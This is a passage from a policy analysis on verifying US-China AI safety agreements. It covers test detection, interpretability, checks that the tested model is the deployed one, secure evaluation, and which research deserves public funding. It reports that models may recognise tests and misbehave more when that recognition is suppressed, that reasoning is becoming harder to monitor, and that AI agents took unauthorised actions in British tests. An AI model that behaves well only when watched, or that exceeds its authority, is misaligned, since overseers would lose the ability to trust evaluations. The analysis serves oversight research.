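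All these tests show how a model behaves during testing, and models can sometimes detect a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of real tasks, detects 90% of tests, and never misbehaves when it detects one. Testers would see misbehaviour in only 0.5% of runs, a tenth of the true rate.

There is evidence that detecting a test affects a model's behaviour. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind discusses an Anthropic study in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved somewhat more often when researchers suppressed the internal patterns associated with recognising a test. Testers can make scenarios more realistic, for example by basing them on records of real use, but they cannot rule out that a model has noticed some small difference.

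### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model is doing from its internal activity instead of its outputs. If this worked reliably, testers could check whether a model behaved well only because it recognised the test.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents one method for describing a model's internal activity in words. A copy of the model learns to turn a snapshot of that activity, a long list of numbers, into a written description. A second copy learns to turn the description back into the numbers. The closer the rebuilt numbers are to the originals, the more information the description must contain. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, this method indicated that the model was treating some scenarios as tests without saying so, and other methods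 supported the finding. But the training rewards accurate reconstruction, which does not guarantee that a description is true.

On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from seeking a complete understanding of models. It now favours work likely to help with safety within about 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text already support some of the company's monitoring, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, according to Smith's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

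The need for such tools is growing because reading a model's outputs and written reasoning may reveal less over time. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Interpretability methods can also produce convincing but false explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after a study in which standard statistics found signs of social emotion in brain scans of a dead fish. The paper points out that several popular interpretability methods give plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. An explanation is therefore credible only if the method gives a clearly different result for such a network.

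Researchers disagree about how much to expect from these methods. Supporters argue that a deceptive model could easily produce reassuring outputs, but that its internal activity would be much harder to fake. The essay *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, whose author used to accept this argument, replies that reading a model's internals has problems as serious as those of reading its outputs. Even if the supporters are right, failing to find a hidden aim might mean only that the tool missed it, though finding one would be strong evidence of danger.

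Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' method starts from two copies of the model, so only someone with the weights can build the translator. China could not rely on a translator that Americans had trained, because they might have trained it to leave things out.

### Whether the tested model is the one in use

A developer that expected its best model to fail a safety test could submit a weaker or more obedient one. Pogorelec notes that outside evaluators cannot currently confirm that the model they tested is the one a company serves to users.

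One way to check that the public version is the model that was tested is to ask it the same secret questions again. If the tested model got 80% of 400 questions right, chance alone would rarely move the score by more than four points, so a replacement that scored 70% would stand out. But this check would miss a replacement that behaved differently only in rare situations, and it cannot be used on models that a company uses only internally.

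For a more exact check, testers record a hash of the weights during the test and compare it with one from the data centre. The hash should also cover the developer's filters and standing instructions, since the same weights can behave differently with different ones. Cryptographic proofs such as FlashProve can tie individual replies to particular weights. *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) lists evaluators and regulators among the possible users.

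A matching hash is strong evidence that the released model is the one that was tested, but a mismatch may be innocent, because developers often adjust a model between outside testing and release. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests secure audit trails that record each change, so that a developer could show that the released model differed only slightly from the tested one. But a small change to the weights can greatly change a model's behaviour, for example by removing its refusals, so it would be safer to repeat the main tests after every change.

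These checks don't show whether a developer has other models. It could offer the tested model to the public and use a stronger one for its own research. Intelligence agencies might notice a powerful model from its effects on the economy, but according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, secret use in AI research or hacking would probably be hard to spot.

### Testing a model without taking it

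The developer wants to keep its weights secret, and the tester wants to keep its questions secret, because a developer that knew the questions could train its model to give the right answers. CAISI avoids this problem with Chinese open-weight models by running them on its own servers. A closed model normally runs on the developer's servers, so the developer could read the questions.

A promise to delete customers' requests is weak protection. *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference* (Kang, 2026) reports that in November the security company Dragos found evidence of privacy failures at several companies that run AI models for customers. Some of the failures involved requests that the companies were not supposed to keep. OpenRouter, which passes requests to such companies, then removed 125 services from its list of services that retain no data.

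A sealed computer like the one proposed for re-running a data centre's jobs could keep both the model and the test questions secret. The developer would supply its model and the tester its questions, both encrypted, and the machine would decrypt them only to run test software that both sides had inspected. It would release the agreed result, along with a hash of the model for later comparison. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, this is nearly solved in theory for basic tests. The weak point is again the security of the chips, though the two governments could partly compensate by guarding the machine together on neutral ground.

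A score alone may not be enough, though, because cheating can inflate it. Someone also has to read what the model did. A Chinese tester who read the full record might learn how to carry out an attack, and an American developer who read it would learn the test questions. Inspectors could work alongside the developer's staff, but they might carry secrets home. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes a jointly built AI "evaluations bot". Like the AI inspector of data centre records, it would give only a verdict, but it could also experiment on the model and retrain it. Both states would first have to trust the bot, which is a weakness it shares with the AI inspector.

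People also disagree about how much of a test should be public. The US government's benchmark for deciding which models count as covered frontier models is classified, so Beijing would learn very little from a model passing it. Taylor wants CAISI to publish a second set of tests. Taylor replies to the objection that this would help people evade them by saying that the algorithms protecting federal computer systems are public too. This comparison is a better argument for publishing a test's methods than for publishing its questions. A good cipher stays secure when everyone knows how it works because its key is secret, and a test's questions are like the key. Gray Swan publishes its methods and results but keeps its questions private.

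National institutes already have some practice working together. The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 jointly, and both have studied cheating in their own evaluations. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) tests for some of the same dangers, including models that copy themselves or change in harmful ways as they gain new tools. But China was not among the founders of the international network of AI institutes that began running joint tests in 2024, and neither Washington nor Beijing has announced a joint test of a closed model. They could start with an open-weight model, which each side's institute would test with its own secret questions before the two compared conclusions. This would show whether they agree on what counts as dangerous, without either side having to reveal any weights.

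### Dong Ting's case for proof

Dong Ting, who studies international security at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (2026) that China and the United States should not wait for trust before they cooperate. Dong begins with the British tests in August, which recorded 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents but no known harm. China sees safety standards built around closed American models as serving American companies, and the United States gets little reassurance from safety pledges that outsiders cannot check. Dong's reason for not waiting is that Cold War arms control worked through monitoring and inspections while the two sides still distrusted each other.

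Dong proposes testing models rigorously before release and then keeping tamper-evident records of which model ran, what tools it used and what it did. Cryptography could prove these facts without exposing the weights. Scientists from China, the United States and other countries would decide together which abilities to test and what evidence to require. Dong concedes that states will still argue about where to draw red lines and where test data come from, and that models may behave differently when they recognise a test. Checks would therefore have to continue after release.

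The word "proof" fits some parts of this programme better than others:

| Claim | What testers can prove today | What they can only make more likely |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous ability | That the model has the ability, if it succeeds honestly | That it lacks the ability, if it fails |
| Safeguards hold | That a particular attack gets through | That no affordable attack gets through |
| Intended behaviour | What the model did in a recorded session | What it will do in situations nobody has tested |
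| Same model | That a short reply came from particular weights | That the developer has no other model in use |

Dong is right that mathematical proof can sometimes settle whether code written by a model does what it should. Taylor gives the similar example of an OpenAI model that solved ten open problems in mathematics and computer science with proofs that anyone can check by computer. But these proofs only cover what a model produces. Nobody can yet prove that a model itself "will not help a terrorist", because nobody has written a precise mathematical statement of that requirement.

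Proof that the real model was tested can still help a great deal, because it removes the suspicion of fraud. Suppose Chinese officials think there is a 30% chance that an American model is dangerous, and it then passes a test that catches 80% of dangerous models and never fails a safe one. If the officials also think that the United States would submit a harmless substitute half the time when its real model was dangerous, the pass lowers their estimate only to about 20%. With proof that the real model was tested, it would fall to 8%. Lowering it to 1% would also require a test that catches nearly 98% of dangerous models, and nobody can yet show that any test does.

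## Which research needs public money

Most of the checks a rival would want are still prototypes or proposals. Companies will do some of the missing research without public money, because it also helps their customers. Governments have to decide which of the rest to fund.

### A test for public funding

A research project has a strong claim on public money if it meets three conditions:

1. **A promise depends on it.** Without the research, a state could not keep the promise or its rival could not check it.
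2. **Companies gain too little from it** to pay for enough of it themselves.
3. **Whoever has to rely on the result can trust it.** For a tool that checks American data centres, that means China.

Verification tools can meet the second condition even if they are very valuable. Suppose a monitoring device would cost $50 million to develop, and there is a 20% chance that the United States and China will sign an agreement that cannot work without it. If the agreement is worth $10 billion to the two countries, developing the device has an expected value of $2 billion. A company that would earn $100 million from selling the device after a signing can expect only $20 million, so it will not spend the $50 million. These numbers are invented, but any tool whose only buyers are the parties to a possible treaty has the same problem. Governments cannot solve it by waiting for the treaty, because Harack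 and colleagues expect the main methods to take about five years of serious effort.

Companies pay for related work, such as Anthropic's FlashProve and the security features in Nvidia's chips. But a rival state needs hardware that withstands attacks by the data centre's own operator, and few customers will pay extra for that.

### Six kinds of research

The table ranks six kinds of research by how directly a promise depends on each.

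| Rank | Research | Promises that depend on it | Would companies pay enough? | Who has to trust the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Verification tools for declared data centres | Pacing, limits on training, a halt | No | The rival |
| 2 | National monitoring of undeclared compute | The same ones | No | The state doing the monitoring |
| 3 | Science of evaluation | Testing, if-then thresholds, limits on open-weight release | Partly | The rival |
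| 4 | Secure data centres | Protecting model weights | Only against weaker attackers | Mainly the owner |
| 5 | Alignment research | Any promise to keep AI under control, but indirectly | Partly | Developers in both countries |
| 6 | Defences against cyber and biological attack | None | Partly for cyber, very little for biology | Nobody abroad |

Verification tools and national monitoring are close in priority because each is of little use without the other. Even a perfect account of every declared chip would miss a large hidden cluster, and finding every hidden cluster would not show what the declared ones are doing. Verification tools come first because they are much less developed, while intelligence agencies already have satellites, budgets and staff. The order would change if governments wanted an agreement soon. IFP points out that the two countries might try to strike a deal before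 the new tools are ready, in which case intelligence agencies would have to do much of the checking.

Evaluation ranks third because companies already test their own models, though they have reasons to make the results look good. The public has to pay for testers whose income does not depend on the results, and for the slow work of finding out what a test result shows, such as how often a model that fails a test could pass it after further training.

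If a state promises only to protect its weights from criminals, it doesn't need to build anything new. But IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* finds that the data centres American companies are building are not on track to withstand advanced state attackers. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a facility that could withstand them using proven technology. Its operators would have to accept limited outside connections, fixed software and tight restrictions on entry, which would put off most commercial customers. Since Beijing does not need this level of security as an assurance, the strongest case for public money here is American national security.

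Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. Progress would make every promise about accidents easier to keep, though no promise in the earlier sections requires a particular result. Without progress, there would be no good way to end a halt to AI development. Companies fund the parts of this research that make their products more reliable. They have less reason to fund methods for controlling systems far more capable than today's, because those methods may take years to become useful and would help their competitors just as much.

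Defences come last because no promise depends on them, and very good ones can slightly weaken a promise. A government that ranked research by how many lives it might save could reasonably put defences first, since they work against terrorists who have made no promises and against states that break theirs. They would also help if the two countries never reached an agreement.

### What governments spend now

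CAISI's official budget is small, at $11.0 million for the fiscal year that ended in September 2026. This figure comes from *NIST Budget Update* by Gates and Szakal (2026), who work for NIST, CAISI's parent agency. The table compares it with other public spending, but the sums cover different kinds of work and should not be added together.

| Government | Amount | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
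| United States | $11.0 million (fiscal 2026) | CAISI |
| United States | Up to $55 million (fiscal 2026) | AI research and measurement at NIST |
| United Kingdom | About £66 million a year (2025) | The AI Security Institute |
| United Kingdom | £59 million over several years from 2024 | Safeguarded AI, a programme that seeks mathematical guarantees of safety |
| European Union | About €9 million (tendered in 2025) | Outside help for the EU's AI Office in assessing dangerous abilities |
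| China | No published figure | State-backed laboratories and institutes, some of which test models |

The NIST figure comes from the advocacy group ARI, which campaigned for the money. The United Kingdom spends £66 million (nearly $90 million) on its institute, about eight times what the United States spends on CAISI, although almost all the leading Western developers are American. China's spending is the hardest to judge because its laboratories receive state money for many purposes and the government does not say how much goes to safety.

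The White House has asked Congress to raise CAISI's budget to $28.0 million for fiscal 2027 and to cut total funding for NIST's laboratory programmes by about 14%, from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. CAISI would have more money to test models, but NIST, its parent agency, would do less of the measurement science that good tests draw on.

Members of Congress have considered larger sums. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee unanimously approved a bill in June to authorise $20 million a year for CAISI until 2032. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that insufficient and proposed an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much CAISI would need. The bill would only permit the spending, and Congress would still have to provide the money each year. The Stand Up for Science Foundation's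 *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* reports that negotiations over the 2027 budget continue and that a temporary funding law expires on 11 December.

The U.S. government has committed far more money to other uses of AI. In July 2026, it pledged $5 billion to boost AI in publicly backed science (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). Even spread over ten years, that would be about 45 times CAISI's current budget each year. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau, which helps track where American chips go, received $235 million for fiscal 2026, a 25% increase.

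None of these budgets shows how much governments spend on verification, but the number of researchers gives a rough idea. IFP writes that barely 50 people worldwide work on technical verification of AI, and calls that count optimistic. If each cost $500,000 a year including equipment, the whole field would cost $25 million a year, less than 0.5% of what Epoch AI estimates Huawei's Horinger data centre cost to build.

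### What IFP would buy

IFP's August 2026 report contains the most detailed American plan for public spending on these problems. Its main proposals are below, with the costs it gives.

| Proposal | Purpose | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A larger CAISI | 184 staff, some of them working inside AI companies | At least $84 million a year |
| AI Verification Consortium | Government, industry and donors agree on goals and fund teams | Not priced |
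| Hardware testbeds | Researchers can try out, tamper with and break verification devices | Tens of millions of dollars for an ideal cluster |
| Prizes | Rewards for solving set problems, and a contest between cheaters and inspectors | Not priced |
| Pilot verifiable data centre | Shows whether the separate tools work together at a reasonable cost | Not priced |
| DARPA and NSF programmes | Working prototypes from the Pentagon's research agency, basic science from the National Science Foundation | Partly from $1.5 billion that the NSF has already set aside for new research organisations in all fields |
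| Secure data centre | Protects model weights from the most capable states | $37–50 million for a proof of concept, $277–345 million at enterprise scale (RAND's estimates) |
| Early warning of new pathogens | Genetic sequencing of samples from travellers, wastewater and clinics | $80 million a year |

IFP treats $84 million as a minimum for CAISI. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump, has recommended between $50 million and $100 million, so some of the administration's allies also support a larger budget. IFP also thinks that CAISI's independence and access to senior officials matter more than its size. That seems right if the aim is to reassure a rival state, because a rival has no reason to believe a large testing agency that cannot publish unwelcome results.

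No organisation is currently responsible for having verification tools ready by the time governments need them, and money alone does not solve that problem. The consortium would address it by deciding which facts the tools should establish and by when, then funding the teams working on them. IFP says donors could set up the consortium without the government, but gives three reasons to involve it. The government may be the only body able to persuade competing companies to work together closely, it knows best what an international agreement would have to check, and its participation would make the tools look more viable.

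The cost of hardware is a more immediate obstacle. A single advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and a full rack of the newest equipment can cost more than $3 million. A university team testing whether a device survives tampering has to be willing to ruin some of this equipment. IFP hopes AI companies and cloud providers will donate much of it.

Small pilots have already started. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by Amodo, describes the company's own trial system, which re-runs a sample of jobs and has network taps on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers and lets a government-funded team attack it. The team controls the test plan and publishes its results, including failures. Amodo would gain from more spending on verification, but a published list of successful attacks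 is still useful evidence.

IFP's simpler prizes would go to anyone who solves a well-defined problem, such as making cryptographic proofs cheaper. An earlier industry contest, ZPrize, paid more than $4 million for speeding up this kind of cryptography, and average improvements ranged from 2.3 to 11.3 times. Another improvement of that size would cut the cost of a FlashProve proof from 72–94 times the cost of running the model to 6–41 times. That is still too much for routine use, but it would let an operator prove many more replies for the same money. The next improvement could be smaller, because FlashProve may already use some of the methods that won the earlier prizes.

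The larger contest is the more original idea. Each team would receive a cluster of less than one megawatt, enough for about 650 H100s, and run real AI work on it. The teams would sign mock agreements, for example to run finished models but not train new ones. They could then win money by breaking an agreement without being caught, or by proving that another team had broken one. The contest would measure how often the tools catch people who are trying hard to evade them, a figure the field mostly lacks. IFP concedes that no contest can reproduce the skill of a leading intelligence service. A tool that survived would still be unproven against China or the United States, but governments could stop spending money on tools that failed.

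IFP wants the pilot verifiable data centre and the secure data centre to be separate buildings. Monitoring devices give thieves more equipment to attack, so a building designed for inspection is harder to protect against theft. The prices suggest that neither would be a large expense by the industry's standards. RAND's enterprise-scale estimate is about 4% to 5% of the cost of Horinger. In a passage that IFP quotes, RAND is highly confident that such a site could protect its contents for five years, but nobody has built one to test this.

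The defensive proposals are larger and less certain. One, IFP's Operation Patchlight, is a three-year national effort that would use AI to help find and repair flaws in widely used open-source software. IFP estimates that AI's cyber skills double roughly every five months, so they would double about seven times during the programme, and a single round of repairs would soon be out of date. Chinese companies use much of the same software, so they would benefit too, without either government having to promise anything.

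Biological defence depends more on public money. IFP argues that AI helps attackers more than defenders, because attackers mostly lack knowledge, while defenders need factories, stockpiles and equipment. Companies have little reason to store respirators or keep a vaccine factory idle for an epidemic that may never come.

### What Project Vela achieved

IFP models the DARPA programme on Project Vela, which it describes as an effort to verify Soviet compliance with the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963. But Vela began in 1959, four years before the treaty, so its history supports IFP's argument better than this description suggests.

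In 1958, experts from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva and concluded that a network of monitoring stations could detect most nuclear tests. New American data soon showed that underground explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than the experts had thought. A government panel recommended a large research programme, and the Pentagon assigned it to the Advanced Research Projects Agency, now DARPA. The programme, called Vela, had three parts. Vela Uniform studied how to detect underground tests from seismic waves, Vela Sierra used ground instruments to look for explosions high in the atmosphere and in space, and Vela Hotel built satellites to look for them from orbit.

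The 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could expect to detect violations from outside the other's territory. It left underground tests legal. Washington wanted at least seven inspections a year to investigate suspicious tremors, and Moscow would allow no more than three. Governments' ability to detect tests therefore shaped which ones they agreed to ban. The first Vela satellites went into orbit on 17 October 1963, a week after the treaty took effect.

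Vela also funded research into how a state might cheat. In 1964, American scientists exploded a nuclear device in a Mississippi salt deposit. Two years later they set off a smaller one in the cavity left by the first, and found that the cavity weakened the seismic signal by a factor of about 70. A detection method that looked reliable against ordinary tests could therefore miss one that a state had tried to hide. IFP's contest would look for similar weaknesses in AI verification before anyone relied on it.

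The programme equipped about 120 seismic stations in some 60 countries with identical instruments and made their records available to scientists. This gave seismologists far better data on earthquakes, which helped to establish the theory of plate tectonics. Foreign scientists could also check American conclusions about a suspicious tremor against the same records. Public funding for AI verification could bring a similar benefit if it paid for open test results and shared equipment.

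Vela did not settle every dispute. In 1979, one of its satellites recorded a double flash over the southern oceans that resembled a nuclear explosion. A White House panel thought it was probably something else, but many intelligence analysts disagreed. Better instruments also did not lead quickly to a wider ban. Governments did not agree on a treaty against all nuclear tests until 1996, and it has still not come into force. Research can make it possible to check an agreement, but governments must also want one.

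### What rivals can research together

Some of this work would be more convincing if the United States and China did it together. Bucknall and colleagues warn that joint research could make AI everywhere more capable in harmful ways, help one rival catch up with the other, reveal military or commercial secrets, or give one side a chance to do damage, for example by hiding a back door in equipment that both use. They conclude that verification methods and shared protocols may be particularly suitable for cooperation.

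Verification does well by these standards. A device that records a hash of network traffic, for example, does not make anyone's model more capable. Its design can be public, and keeping it secret would defeat its purpose, because both sides have to understand the device before they will rely on it. Protocols, such as rules for how many attempts a model gets in a test, have similar advantages. Tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons are riskier to share. National monitoring is the least suitable, because a state that revealed how it finds hidden data centres would show its rival how to hide them.

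The United States has shared safety technology with a rival before. In the early 1960s, it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. An accidental or unauthorised Soviet launch would have killed Americans, so the United States gained from better Soviet locks. Bucknall and colleagues add that the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing secrets about the weapons. Later locks were part of the weapon's inner design, and the United States reportedly refused to share the technology with China in the 1990s for fear of revealing too much.

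The same reasoning could help decide which AI safety methods to share. A way of containing AI agents during tests would be a good candidate if the United States could explain it without describing the model inside. Methods that work only with details of how a company trains its models would be poor candidates. American developers might also prefer to share safety methods early, before the methods become tied to the design of particular systems.

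American and Chinese scientists already work together more than their governments do. Bucknall and colleagues report that they write more papers together than researchers from any other pair of countries. In AI safety, China overtook the United Kingdom in 2017 as the main source of foreign co-authors for American researchers, although most such American papers have no foreign authors. Shih and colleagues discuss how to develop verification tools through research that both sides trust.

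Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, prefers an alternative to joint laboratories that he calls "AI safety in parallel", in which each country does its own work. This avoids most of the dangers above, and it suits alignment and evaluation, where each side can publish methods and the other can try them on its own models. It is not enough for verification tools, because China cannot judge an American device that it has never examined. The two countries could still build devices separately and exchange them, so that each could try to break the other's.

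### Whether a rival would trust the tools

Critics of public funding can object that Beijing will distrust any tool the US government has paid for. IFP admits that official involvement might reduce foreign confidence. It would like other governments to take part or at least observe, but thinks starting quickly matters more.

Recent events at CAISI strengthen the objection. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that the centre has been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and that its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) adds that it has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. According to the centre's 2027 budget request, the extra money would pay for safety tests and help secure American "dominance over foreign competitors". Chinese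 officials would be unwise to accept a verdict from such a body without checking it.

They might still accept a tool that they could take apart, because the builder's reputation would then matter much less. Suppose the United States builds 20 identical monitoring devices for its data centres. Chinese engineers choose ten at random to dismantle, and the other ten go into use. If someone had tampered with three of the 20, there is an 89% chance that the engineers would dismantle at least one of them. However, the engineers would have to recognise the tampering, and a flaw in the shared design would be present in every device, so China would need the full design as well.

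IFP's preference for speed therefore makes sense only for some tools. An American team can build a testbed or a network tap now and let Chinese engineers examine or redesign it later. But with a chip that contains secret keys, China would have to trust everyone who handled the keys from the start. If rival governments want to use such chips as evidence, they should agree on how to make the chips before a factory produces millions.

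### Whether someone else could pay

Donors and companies already pay for part of this research. RAND used philanthropic gifts and its own income for its study of secure data centres, and Anthropic published FlashProve's code. IFP wants donors to fund the prizes and suggests that new American philanthropy might make the NSF programme unnecessary. The verification field receives $25 million a year, which a single wealthy donor could double.

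Donors could probably pay for most early prototypes, and governments should not delay these by insisting on running the work themselves. But the field also needs things that donors cannot arrange, such as having an intelligence agency attack a device to test it, monitoring foreign data centres, and opening a government site to Chinese inspectors. Donors can also lose interest, whereas an agreement may need working equipment and trained inspectors for decades.

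Companies have limited motives to fund this research, and they also have a conflict of interest. A company that pays for the tool that checks its own data centres may prefer one that is cheap and easy to satisfy. Companies can reasonably supply chips and engineers, as IFP proposes, if they do not choose the attackers or decide which results to publish. NIST's draft security guidelines for AI data centres are an example of work that companies can contribute to without controlling.

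### When safety research makes AI more capable

Some safety research also makes AI more powerful. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Researchers developed it partly to make models follow human wishes, and it also made them much more useful. A government that paid for another such method might speed up the race it was trying to make safer. If it published the method, the country that was behind could gain as much as the leader.

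This objection is serious for some alignment research but weak for most of the spending proposed here. Power sensors, wastewater tests for viruses and satellite surveys don't improve models. The objection applies mildly to evaluation, since a developer can use a good test of a dangerous skill as a training target. Tools that repair software are riskier because attackers can use them to find flaws, so the software's maintainers should get them first.

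For alignment, a funding agency could ask whether companies would soon find the method anyway. If so, public money would have little effect on safety or capability, and the agency should spend it elsewhere. If not, the agency must weigh the added safety against the added capability, and may decide not to publish the work or not to fund it. Under Dean and Larsen's rules for pacing, alignment work that also adds capability would count against a company's limit on capabilities research even if publicly funded, which would give the company a reason to choose projects that improve only safety.
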